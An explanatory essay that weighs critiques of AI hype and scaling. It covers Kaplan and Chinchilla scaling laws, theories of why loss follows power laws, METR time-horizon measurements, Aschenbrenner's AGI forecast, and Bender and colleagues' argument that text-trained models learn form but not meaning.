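# Critiques of AI Hype and Scaling: What They Argue and How Well They Explain the Mechanisms

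## What scaling means and what its critics dispute

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text and, with further training, can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), the amount of training data, or the amount of computation. The gains have been large and fairly regular. Some researchers and investors extrapolate them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do any job a person can do at a computer. Others call such forecasts hype, arguing that making models larger will stop producing worthwhile gains, that such models will never be generally intelligent, or that the usual tests overstate what the models can do.

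In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a review of internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors, less than a year away. In the same month the writer Ramez Naam argued the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He holds that AI does far worse on real work than forecasts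 based on test scores imply, and that the gap is widening. METR and Naam could both be right, since METR's figures are for the speed of improvement on well-defined tasks and Naam's are for the level of performance on real work.

### How models learn and how people measure them

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Loss is the average penalty over a sample of text, and lower is better.

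Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.9, perplexity is about 6.7. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead converts losses into probabilities, with p = e^(−loss). By this measure, the same improvement raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 15%. None of these figures is enough to determine whether the model can debug a program.

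Developers lower the loss in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Many then add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards answers that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic. The believer argues that if a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that success and the success rate can climb from there. Developers can also use more inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer, which grows when the model reasons at length or makes several attempts.

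Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. METR uses one such set to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR records how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to the results and finds where the curve crosses 50%, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method. Lee (2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, though the margin on the second estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) put the doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days.

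### The two standard formulas

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or training computation. The best-known early ones come from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the neural-network design behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed power laws, in which multiplying an input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor:

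L = (N_c / N)^0.076

L = (D_c / D)^0.095

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (excluding those that encode vocabulary and position), D the number of training tokens, and C the training computation when developers divide it optimally between model size and data. The fitted constants N_c, D_c and C_c are 8.8 × 10^13 parameters, 5.4 × 10^13 tokens and 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. Their values depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Each formula holds only when the other factors are not the bottleneck. The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19, about 5% less, for a model twice that size. Because the exponents are so small, each further gain requires a larger increase in parameters, data or computation than the last.

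Kaplan and colleagues noted that their formulas, taken literally, imply that loss falls toward zero, which no model can reach because text contains real uncertainty. They also calculated that their trends for data and computation would contradict each other at around 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, with a loss near 1.7, though they warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten. The trends conflict because their recipe increases data much more slowly than model size.

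Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, changed the recipe. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss an ideal predictor would still have because of the uncertainty in the text itself. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Since adding parameters or data shrinks only the corresponding term, a developer who scales just one soon sees little improvement.

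Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model sees fewer tokens. Minimising L under that constraint gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best division leaves the two shortfalls roughly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio of tokens to parameters varies with computation as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which barely changes because α and β are nearly equal. The usual rule is 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the budget to build a model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times the data; on the newer result, both should grow about 3.2 times. Part of the difference arose because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) in all their runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

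Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training the older Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Their formula, with the more precise constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), gives a loss of about 1.92 for Chinchilla and 1.97 for Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The 0.05 difference in loss accompanied a gain that any user of the two models could notice, but the formula predicts only the loss.

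The formula's constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted it to 240 data points and estimated B at about 2,085, with a very wide margin of error. The difference between its constants and the original set was highly significant. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used for the fit and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating such a law as a local empirical model, which seems right because the formula is more dependable for dividing a budget than for forecasts over many powers of ten. Even its budget advice covers only training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but that developers now often train small models far beyond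 that ratio because they are cheap to run. There are several theories of why loss follows a power law, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as open.

### Four claims that people run together

Both formulas predict only pretraining loss. Their inputs are parameters, tokens and operations, so predicting a date requires added assumptions about money, chips and better algorithms. The formulas do not predict abilities either. Kaplan and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, and Hu and colleagues report that while average loss falls smoothly, performance on single tasks may improve, level off or get worse. The formulas also contain no measure of economic effects.

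It therefore helps to keep four claims apart:

- Loss will keep falling as developers scale up pretraining.
- The abilities of AI systems will keep growing.
- Current methods suffice for general intelligence. In its boldest version, the strong scaling hypothesis, merely enlarging them is enough.
- The economy will change soon.

A critique of one of these claims does not refute the others. If pretraining loss stopped falling, abilities could still grow through reinforcement learning or inference compute. METR's review of Anthropic suggests another route. METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the recent acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Systems well short of general intelligence could still upend an industry, and very able ones may change little for a while. In May 2026, Faster, Please! argued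 in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record for autonomous work would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

Much of the apparent disagreement about scaling is between people making different claims. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on their site AI as Normal Technology, see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Patel put the probability of AGI by 2040 at 70%, but his estimate covers scaling together with algorithmic progress and better hardware, so it is consistent with their claim.

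The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a similarly mixed position. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026, he calls the programming tool Claude Code a real advance and grants that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is very good at coding compared with earlier models. But he attributes much of the recent gain to added tools such as code interpreters, and sees no evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence. He therefore accepts that AI is getting better at coding but denies that larger models account for it. Another coding record would not refute him, and his essay gives no reason to think that coding ability has stopped improving.

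### Hype and the burden of explanation

Hype here means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them. Enthusiasm or a financial interest does not by itself make a claim hype. Whether a forecast is hype depends on the evidence available when someone makes it, regardless of whether it comes true. Sceptics can also make claims that go beyond their evidence.

Anyone who predicts that progress will stop should be able to answer three questions:

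1. What is supposed to stop improving: loss, benchmark scores, reliability at real work, or something else?
2. By what process? This is the mechanism, and "no exponential lasts forever" does not supply one.
3. What observation would show the critic wrong?

A critic who doesn't say exactly what they dispute can switch targets whenever a model succeeds. Critics who predict a slowdown without explaining what would cause it have little to rely on except analogies with other technologies that slowed down. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a trendline gives no sign that it is about to flatten. They mean this as a warning to people who extrapolate, but it applies just as much to anyone who predicts a plateau from the shape of the line.

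Optimists, like critics, need to say what they expect to happen, by what process, and what would show them to be wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, is a useful test because it covers more of this than most forecasts do. He considers it "strikingly plausible" that AI systems could take over the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He bases this on several trends. Training computation grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms contribute about as much again, in the sense that the same result takes a third of the computation a year later. He combines the two into "effective compute". He then adds the gains from "unhobbling", his term for step-by-step reasoning, tools and other changes that let a model use abilities it already has.

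From these trends, Aschenbrenner expects about 100,000 times more effective compute in the four years after GPT-4, comparable to the increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He likens that earlier increase to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and expects another to bring models to the level of experts. But half an order of magnitude a year from each source gives only a 10,000-fold increase over four years. His stated range is 1,000 to 1,000,000, and his best guess requires compute or algorithms to improve faster than the trend.

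The last link, from loss to ability, is weaker. A scaling law might convert effective compute into loss, but no formula converts loss into school years. Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison with human ages is difficult and flawed, but still rests his conclusion on it. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) lists "Trust the trendlines" first among his points, and Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed his case as basically an exercise in extending trendlines. They are right about the step from computation to ability, but less fair to the rest of the essay, where he names his inputs and gives yearly rates for computation and algorithms, though not for unhobbling, which he finds the hardest of the three to measure.

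Aschenbrenner also says he could be wrong if training text runs short before anyone finds a substitute, if unhobbling stops at expert chatbots that never become independent workers, or if the long trends break. His deadline is the end of 2027, which was still more than a year away in November 2026. METR's review partly supports him. It found no evidence of anything that would greatly slow progress over the next twelve months, though METR had no confidence in that conclusion. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still serves mainly as an assistant in their research, which is less than Aschenbrenner predicted.

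## Why larger models predict text better: the proposed explanations

The standard scaling formulas don't explain why loss falls, so they offer little guidance on when it should stop falling. A theory of scaling has to explain why the curve is a power law, and the more ambitious theories also derive the exponent, which determines how much loss falls with each doubling of a resource. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, described the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood and counted at least three proposed explanations. Researchers have since added several more.

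Each of these theories identifies a bottleneck, so a critic of AI hype could argue that scaling will stop because developers are about to hit one.

### Approximating a function over the data

One family of explanations treats training as a kind of curve fitting, in which the model approximates a true function from a text to the probabilities of the next token. Data stored as long lists of numbers could vary in thousands of directions, but real data vary in far fewer. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point in the data is their intrinsic dimension, d, and the surface on which the data lie is the data manifold.

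Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, connected this dimension to the exponent. In a simplified version of the argument, a model with N parameters divides the manifold into about N cells and fits a straight piece of function in each. Halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells, so the width s shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight piece is proportional to s², and a loss that squares the error is therefore proportional to s⁴:

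avoidable loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

When the dimension d is higher, loss falls more slowly as parameters are added. Halving the avoidable loss takes 8 times as many parameters if d is 12, and nearly 10,000 times as many if d is 53. Those are roughly the dimensions needed to reproduce the parameter exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues (0.34) and Kaplan and colleagues (0.076). Because d can be chosen to match either exponent, the theory predicts little until someone measures d separately. Sharma and Kaplan did so for some small datasets and found that the dimension predicted the exponent. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether this result carries over to large language models.

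*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to data and separates two effects. When the model is small and data are plentiful, the model cannot resolve the fine structure of the manifold, and the exponent depends on the data. If developers instead hold the data fixed and enlarge the model indefinitely, the loss approaches a level set by the data, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the model's width. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two effects occur together, with a data-dependent exponent for the scarce resource and an exponent of 1 for the plentiful one. This gives a mechanism for the plateau that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies when a developer scales only one resource.

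### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model needs some physics to continue a conversation between physicists, and arithmetic to complete a sum. They assume that such knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which a model has either learned or not, and that models learn the most useful pieces first. They also assume that how often each piece is needed follows a power law, so the k-th most common piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Adding up these shares for the pieces that a model still lacks after learning n of them gives an avoidable loss proportional to n^(−α).

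With α = 1, the most common skill matters for 61% of predictions, the second most common for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. The requirements and gains below assume that every prediction that needs a missing skill has one extra unit of loss, that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, and that a model must see some minimum number of examples to learn a skill.

| Skills learned | Avoidable loss left | Parameters needed | Training data needed |
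|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 1× | 1× |
| 20 | 0.030 | 2× | 4× |
| 40 | 0.015 | 4× | 16× |
| 80 | 0.008 | 8× | 64× |

Doubling the number of skills learned halves the remaining loss. The amount of data needed grows faster than the number of parameters because later skills are rarer. A skill twice as far down the list appears a quarter as often.

Average loss can fall smoothly even when the model learns individual skills suddenly. When the model learns the eleventh skill, the extra loss on predictions that need it drops from 1 to 0. Those are only 0.5% of all predictions, so the average moves from 0.058 to 0.053. A test of that skill would therefore show a jump even though a plot of average loss slopes gently. This is relevant to the later dispute over emergent abilities.

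Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task they had built to satisfy its assumptions. The task had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the total loss fell smoothly.

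The results for language were less clear. On Pythia, a family of openly available models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083, leaving out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. Loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one, which fits the theory only if most predictions depend on several skills. To look for the skills directly, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose prediction depended on similar parameters. In one group, for example, each token was the next number in a sequence. Under the theory, the group sizes should have fallen off with a slope of 1.08, but the measured slope was 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes the parameter exponents of both Kaplan and Hoffmann,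 so the measurement is a weak test of the theory.

The paper calls discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption". Some later work supports the assumption. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that don't show up in the average. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model makes accurate predictions for parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The model also gives an exponent of zero, meaning no power-law improvement, if the frequency of the kth most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/k. Word frequencies roughly follow that pattern, but skill frequencies may not.

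In this theory, there is always a rarer skill left to learn, but the data sets a limit because a model cannot learn a skill that its training text hardly ever uses. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to repeated text and notes that further passes over the same corpus create no new rare skills. A critic could make a serious argument from this limit by naming an important skill that people seldom write down. That argument would apply only to pretraining on existing text, since a developer might still commission examples of the skill or teach it through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

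### Packing many features into few dimensions

Inside a language model, each token is represented as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. A model a few thousand numbers wide has to represent more than fifty thousand different tokens, as well as more abstract concepts. Each of these features has a direction, but only a few thousand directions can all be at right angles to each other. The directions therefore overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, in which activating one feature also slightly activates others.

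Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied the effect in a toy model trained to compress a long list of features into m numbers and reconstruct the list from them. They controlled the overlap through weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls parameters towards zero. With little overlap, the model kept the most common features and dropped the rest, so its loss depended on feature frequencies much as in the skills theory. With strong overlap, it kept all the features, and its loss fell in proportion to 1/m for many different frequency patterns.

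When a model's m-dimensional space holds far more than m directions, even the best arrangement leaves typical overlaps of about 1/√m between them. The error from interference is proportional to the square of the overlap, or 1/m. Typical overlaps are 0.032 in a model 1,000 numbers wide and 0.016 in one 4,000 wide, so the wider model has a quarter of the interference error.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of real models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), which is close to the predicted 1/m but slightly slower. The comparison does not isolate the effect of width, because developers usually make wider models deeper too. They acknowledge that they do not know how depth contributes.

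When Liu and colleagues extrapolate to infinite width, the loss stays above zero, which they attribute to uncertainty in language itself. In the Chinchilla family, the parameter count grows as about m^2.5, where m is the width, so doubling the width to halve the interference takes nearly six times as many parameters. They conclude that this kind of scaling "is reaching its limits" because it is inefficient, though still possible. They also propose training models in ways that encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, which critics who quote the claim about limits ought to mention.

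### Deriving the exponent from the text itself

Data dimension and skill frequency are both hard to measure in natural language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two quantities that researchers can estimate. It claims to present the first theory that quantitatively predicts a language model's scaling exponent. The theory covers the case where only the amount of data limits the model, not its size or the available computation.

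One quantity, γ, describes how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could still remove is proportional to n^(−γ). The other, β, describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, as n^(−β). In a dataset of D tokens, random noise in the measured links is about D^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a distant token only if the link stands out from the noise, so the usable context n* ends where the two are equal:

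n*^(−β) = D^(−1/2), which gives n* = D^(1/(2β))

Putting this length into the formula for uncertainty gives the prediction:

avoidable loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach, so that its reach is the main limit on its performance.

For TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and cut the avoidable loss by 35%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, and the same increase in data should cut the avoidable loss by 28%. When the authors trained small transformers on both datasets, the measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margins of error, over up to ten of the first twelve data points for TinyStories and all eight for WikiText.

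That is a better test than most theories of scaling have faced, but it has two weaknesses. Cagnetta and colleagues say that they fitted no free parameters, yet they estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible. Models of several designs gave consistent values, which makes this less of a concern. The larger problem is that the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. In WikiText, the statistical link between tokens already follows a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the scaling exponent could change once there is enough data to make longer contexts usable. This is a concrete reason why a scaling trend might bend, in either direction.

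### Whether the text matters at all

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents barely depend on the text. They write the loss as

L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time adjusted for the size of each step, m is width, ℓ is depth and L₀ is the floor. The first term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, the training signal fades as a power law. The width term is the interference from superposition, and the depth term arises because layers make similar corrections whose errors average out. Different data or designs change a, b and c but leave the exponents alone. If a developer divides computation optimally, the avoidable loss falls as C^(−1/6), so ten times the computation removes about a third of it.

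The formula fits the Chinchilla data and two other model families well. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. But in their main fits, they fixed the exponents in advance and excluded models with too little training. Their case also draws heavily on three papers they wrote with collaborators, and they say the hypothesis needs more verification.

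They suggest that their account and that of Cagnetta and colleagues may both hold, with exponents that depend on the data describing early training and fixed ones describing later training. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. It reports power laws in models trained on random walks through networks of points, even though this data has no power law built in. But the exponents shifted steadily when models were trained on progressively simpler versions of language, which counts against the view that exponents are fixed.

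These exponents imply very different amounts of resource growth for the same improvement. For each exponent, the table shows how much the resource must grow to halve the part of the loss that depends on that resource.

| Basis of the exponent | Resource | Exponent | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, fit to Pythia | Parameters | 0.083 | 4,200× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fit | Parameters | 0.34 | 8× |
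| Liu and Gore, theory | Parameters | 1/3 | 8× |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, theory for WikiText | Data | 0.141 | 140× |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, theory for TinyStories | Data | 0.185 | 42× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fit | Data | 0.28 | 12× |
| Liu and Gore, theory | Data | 1/3 | 8× |

The Pythia figure looks so bad partly because it comes from a formula that counts all of the loss as avoidable. A formula that includes a floor of unavoidable loss leaves less to remove and gives a steeper exponent.

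### Where the gains would end

None of these theories predicts a point at which scaling stops helping. Under a power law, the gains shrink but never reach zero, so progress would end when developers stopped paying for it or could no longer obtain some input. The theories differ on which input that is. Under the skills theory and Cagnetta's, a shortage of new text is a serious obstacle. Liu and Gore hold that pretraining runs short of training steps, not text, and that a developer with enough varied data may keep lowering the loss by reusing it. A critic who predicts that progress will stop because text is running out is therefore taking a side in an unresolved scientific dispute.

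There is more agreement that some uncertainty is irreducible. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines each task's ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. No model of any size can exceed it. Extra context, such as a retrieved document, can raise the ceiling when information is missing. In creative writing, differences of taste keep it permanently below perfect reliability, but for a formal proof or a fully specified program the ceiling is perfect reliability. The loss on code stays above zero because nobody can guess exactly which of many correct programs a programmer will write, but a model needs to produce only one that works. The floor in a scaling law is therefore a poor argument that models must fail at mathematics or coding.

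A stall in practice may also come from poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with different combinations of these settings. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, but poor tuning can still make a run disappointing.

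These theories, like the formulas, do not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to predict. Loss is therefore related to ability, but no theory explains how to infer a model's abilities from its loss. Hu and colleagues got better forecasts on 66 tasks by giving a neural network the losses on individual tokens, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points against 3.56 for a standard formula based on average loss. However, their method does not explain the performance it predicts. The skills theory could in principle both predict and explain abilities, since the frequency of a skill in the training text would show when a model should learn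 it. This would require a reliable list of skills and their frequencies, and Michaud and colleagues had only a rough one, from a model with 19 million parameters.

The theories also leave out most of what reinforcement learning, inference compute and outside tools contribute. They represent better algorithms only as changes to the coefficients. Liu and Gore mention Muon, a newer method for adjusting parameters during training, which appears to speed up learning by a constant factor but leave the exponent about the same.

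Researchers have no agreed theory of why scaling works. Liu and Gore describe the existing proposals as a "zoo", and Majumdar notes that researchers recently named deriving the exponents from first principles as a central open problem. Critics therefore cannot cite settled science to show that larger models must stop improving at some particular size. They can make conditional arguments, such as the one about rare skills, and state which theory each depends on. Optimists have the better record to point to, since loss has followed the curves over many orders of magnitude, but they also lack an agreed explanation of why it should continue to do so over the next few.

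## Bender and colleagues: models that learn form but not meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has argued since before the release of ChatGPT that a language model can predict text more and more accurately and still learn nothing about what the text means. Her argument concerns what any system can learn from text, so it applies to models of any size. It implies that falling loss measures progress towards something other than understanding, though it gives no reason to expect loss to stop falling.

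### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller set out the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding). According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, the dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, and the paper won an award at a leading conference in the field.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or sounds. Meaning is a relation M between expressions and communicative intents:

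M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is something a person might say and i is what that person wants to get across by saying it. Understanding means working out i from e. The intent usually concerns something outside language. Someone who asks a friend to open the window wants the window open, and to understand the request, the friend needs to know more than which words tend to follow "window".

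The argument then runs:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. Training text contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the link.
4. A system trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion depends on the third premise. A scientist can work out from tree rings which years were wet, even though the rings contain no rain. Bender and Koller defend the third premise mainly with thought experiments.

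In the best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. This works for small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B to build one, O can pass for B with the kind of encouragement B used to send. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

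Bender and Koller also imagine a learner that reads all the Java code on GitHub, a large public store of programs, but never sees a program run or any sample inputs and outputs. They think nobody could reasonably expect this learner to execute a program, since its training never included what the code does.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", found that it could not complete the sum, and argued that no model trained only on text could do so. GPT-3, released by OpenAI the same year, was also trained only on text, and it solved two-digit additions almost perfectly when its prompt included a few worked examples. Its design was close to GPT-2's, but it had more than a hundred times as many parameters and was trained on far more text. Scaling therefore overcame a failure that they had attributed to training only on text.

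### From parrots to the AI con

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Most of their answer concerned the problems that size creates. Larger models consume more energy, and the people most exposed to the environmental damage are often those least likely to benefit. Larger datasets are harder to document and overrepresent dominant viewpoints. They recommended weighing these problems first, choosing and documenting data with care, and pursuing research other than ever larger models. They also acknowledged that large models had improved on various tasks, so they were not using "too big" to mean that models had stopped improving with size.

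The paper makes the form-and-meaning argument through the phrase "stochastic parrots" in its title. The blog post *artificial nor intelligent* quotes the paper's definition with approval: a language model stitches together pieces of language it has seen, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine", without reference to meaning. Readers supply the coherence by interpreting the result with their own linguistic skill. This added an explanation of why people overestimate such systems, which Bender and Koller had not needed for their argument about learning.

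Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, recalls that Google made the paper an enormous news story by firing her co-authors, and that she has followed the phrase on social media ever since. Mitchell (2026), one of those co-authors, defends the phrase on narrower grounds in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She writes that it names a mistake in logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a reply from a critic, accepts that the paper warned about this mistake but denies that the phrase was originally used to make that argument. The critic also notes that Mitchell now applies the label only to language models, not to whole AI systems. That is a substantial concession, since most people now use a model inside a product that can also search, run code and check results.

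In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the critique to the whole industry. They call "AI" a marketing term for unrelated technologies, from loan decisions to machine translation, and argue that grouping them makes each look more intelligent than it would alone. They accept that some well-tested tools are worth using, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists read scans. Bender and Hanna define hype as exaggeration about something that customers or investors are supposed to buy into early so they don't miss out. A claim can be hype in this sense and still be true, so showing that a forecast helps sell a product does not show that the forecast is wrong.

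Bender and Hanna object to AGI on different grounds. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, a published extract from the book, they say that general intelligence has no accepted definition, that the idea has racist origins and that it "is not something that can be measured". They give the good example of a 2023 Microsoft paper that claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributed differences between racial groups mostly to genetics. After Bender and Hanna complained, Microsoft's researchers removed the citation and the definition.

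This counts against careless talk of humanlike intelligence, but it gives no reason why larger models should stop improving. Someone can predict that a system will do any job a person can do at a computer without ranking minds on a single scale. They need a list of jobs and a way to check the work. Bender and Hanna give a similar working definition in *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book: a system that does a variety of tasks as well as or better than humans. Their complaint about scaling, in a passage of the book quoted by Eye magazine, is that the industry is in a "mad dash towards ever-larger models" that consume ever more energy. That complaint would apply even if every larger model worked better than the last.

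### How much of the world gets into text

People write largely in response to the world, so their text carries traces of it. Let w stand for a possible state of affairs. The best possible prediction of the next word, given the text so far, is

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | w, text) × p(w | text)

where the sum runs over all the possible states. Suppose a letter makes it 80% likely that it rained last night. If it rained, the writer calls the street "wet" with probability 0.95, and otherwise with probability 0.1. The best forecast for "wet" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. A predictor that cannot tell whether it rained will do worse on average. Training that lowers the loss therefore rewards a model for tracking the facts behind the text, at least where those facts affect the words.

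This is a serious problem for the third premise, though part of the premise survives. A model can get the right probabilities without representing rain explicitly, and no amount of text can distinguish two worlds that would produce exactly the same text. For example, a text-only learner can read that the heart sits slightly to the left and that a person facing north has east on the right. It could answer every written question about the words "left" and "right", but nothing in the text would show it which side of an actual room is the left. That is a gap in meaning as Bender and Koller define it, but it would hardly ever affect work done in text.

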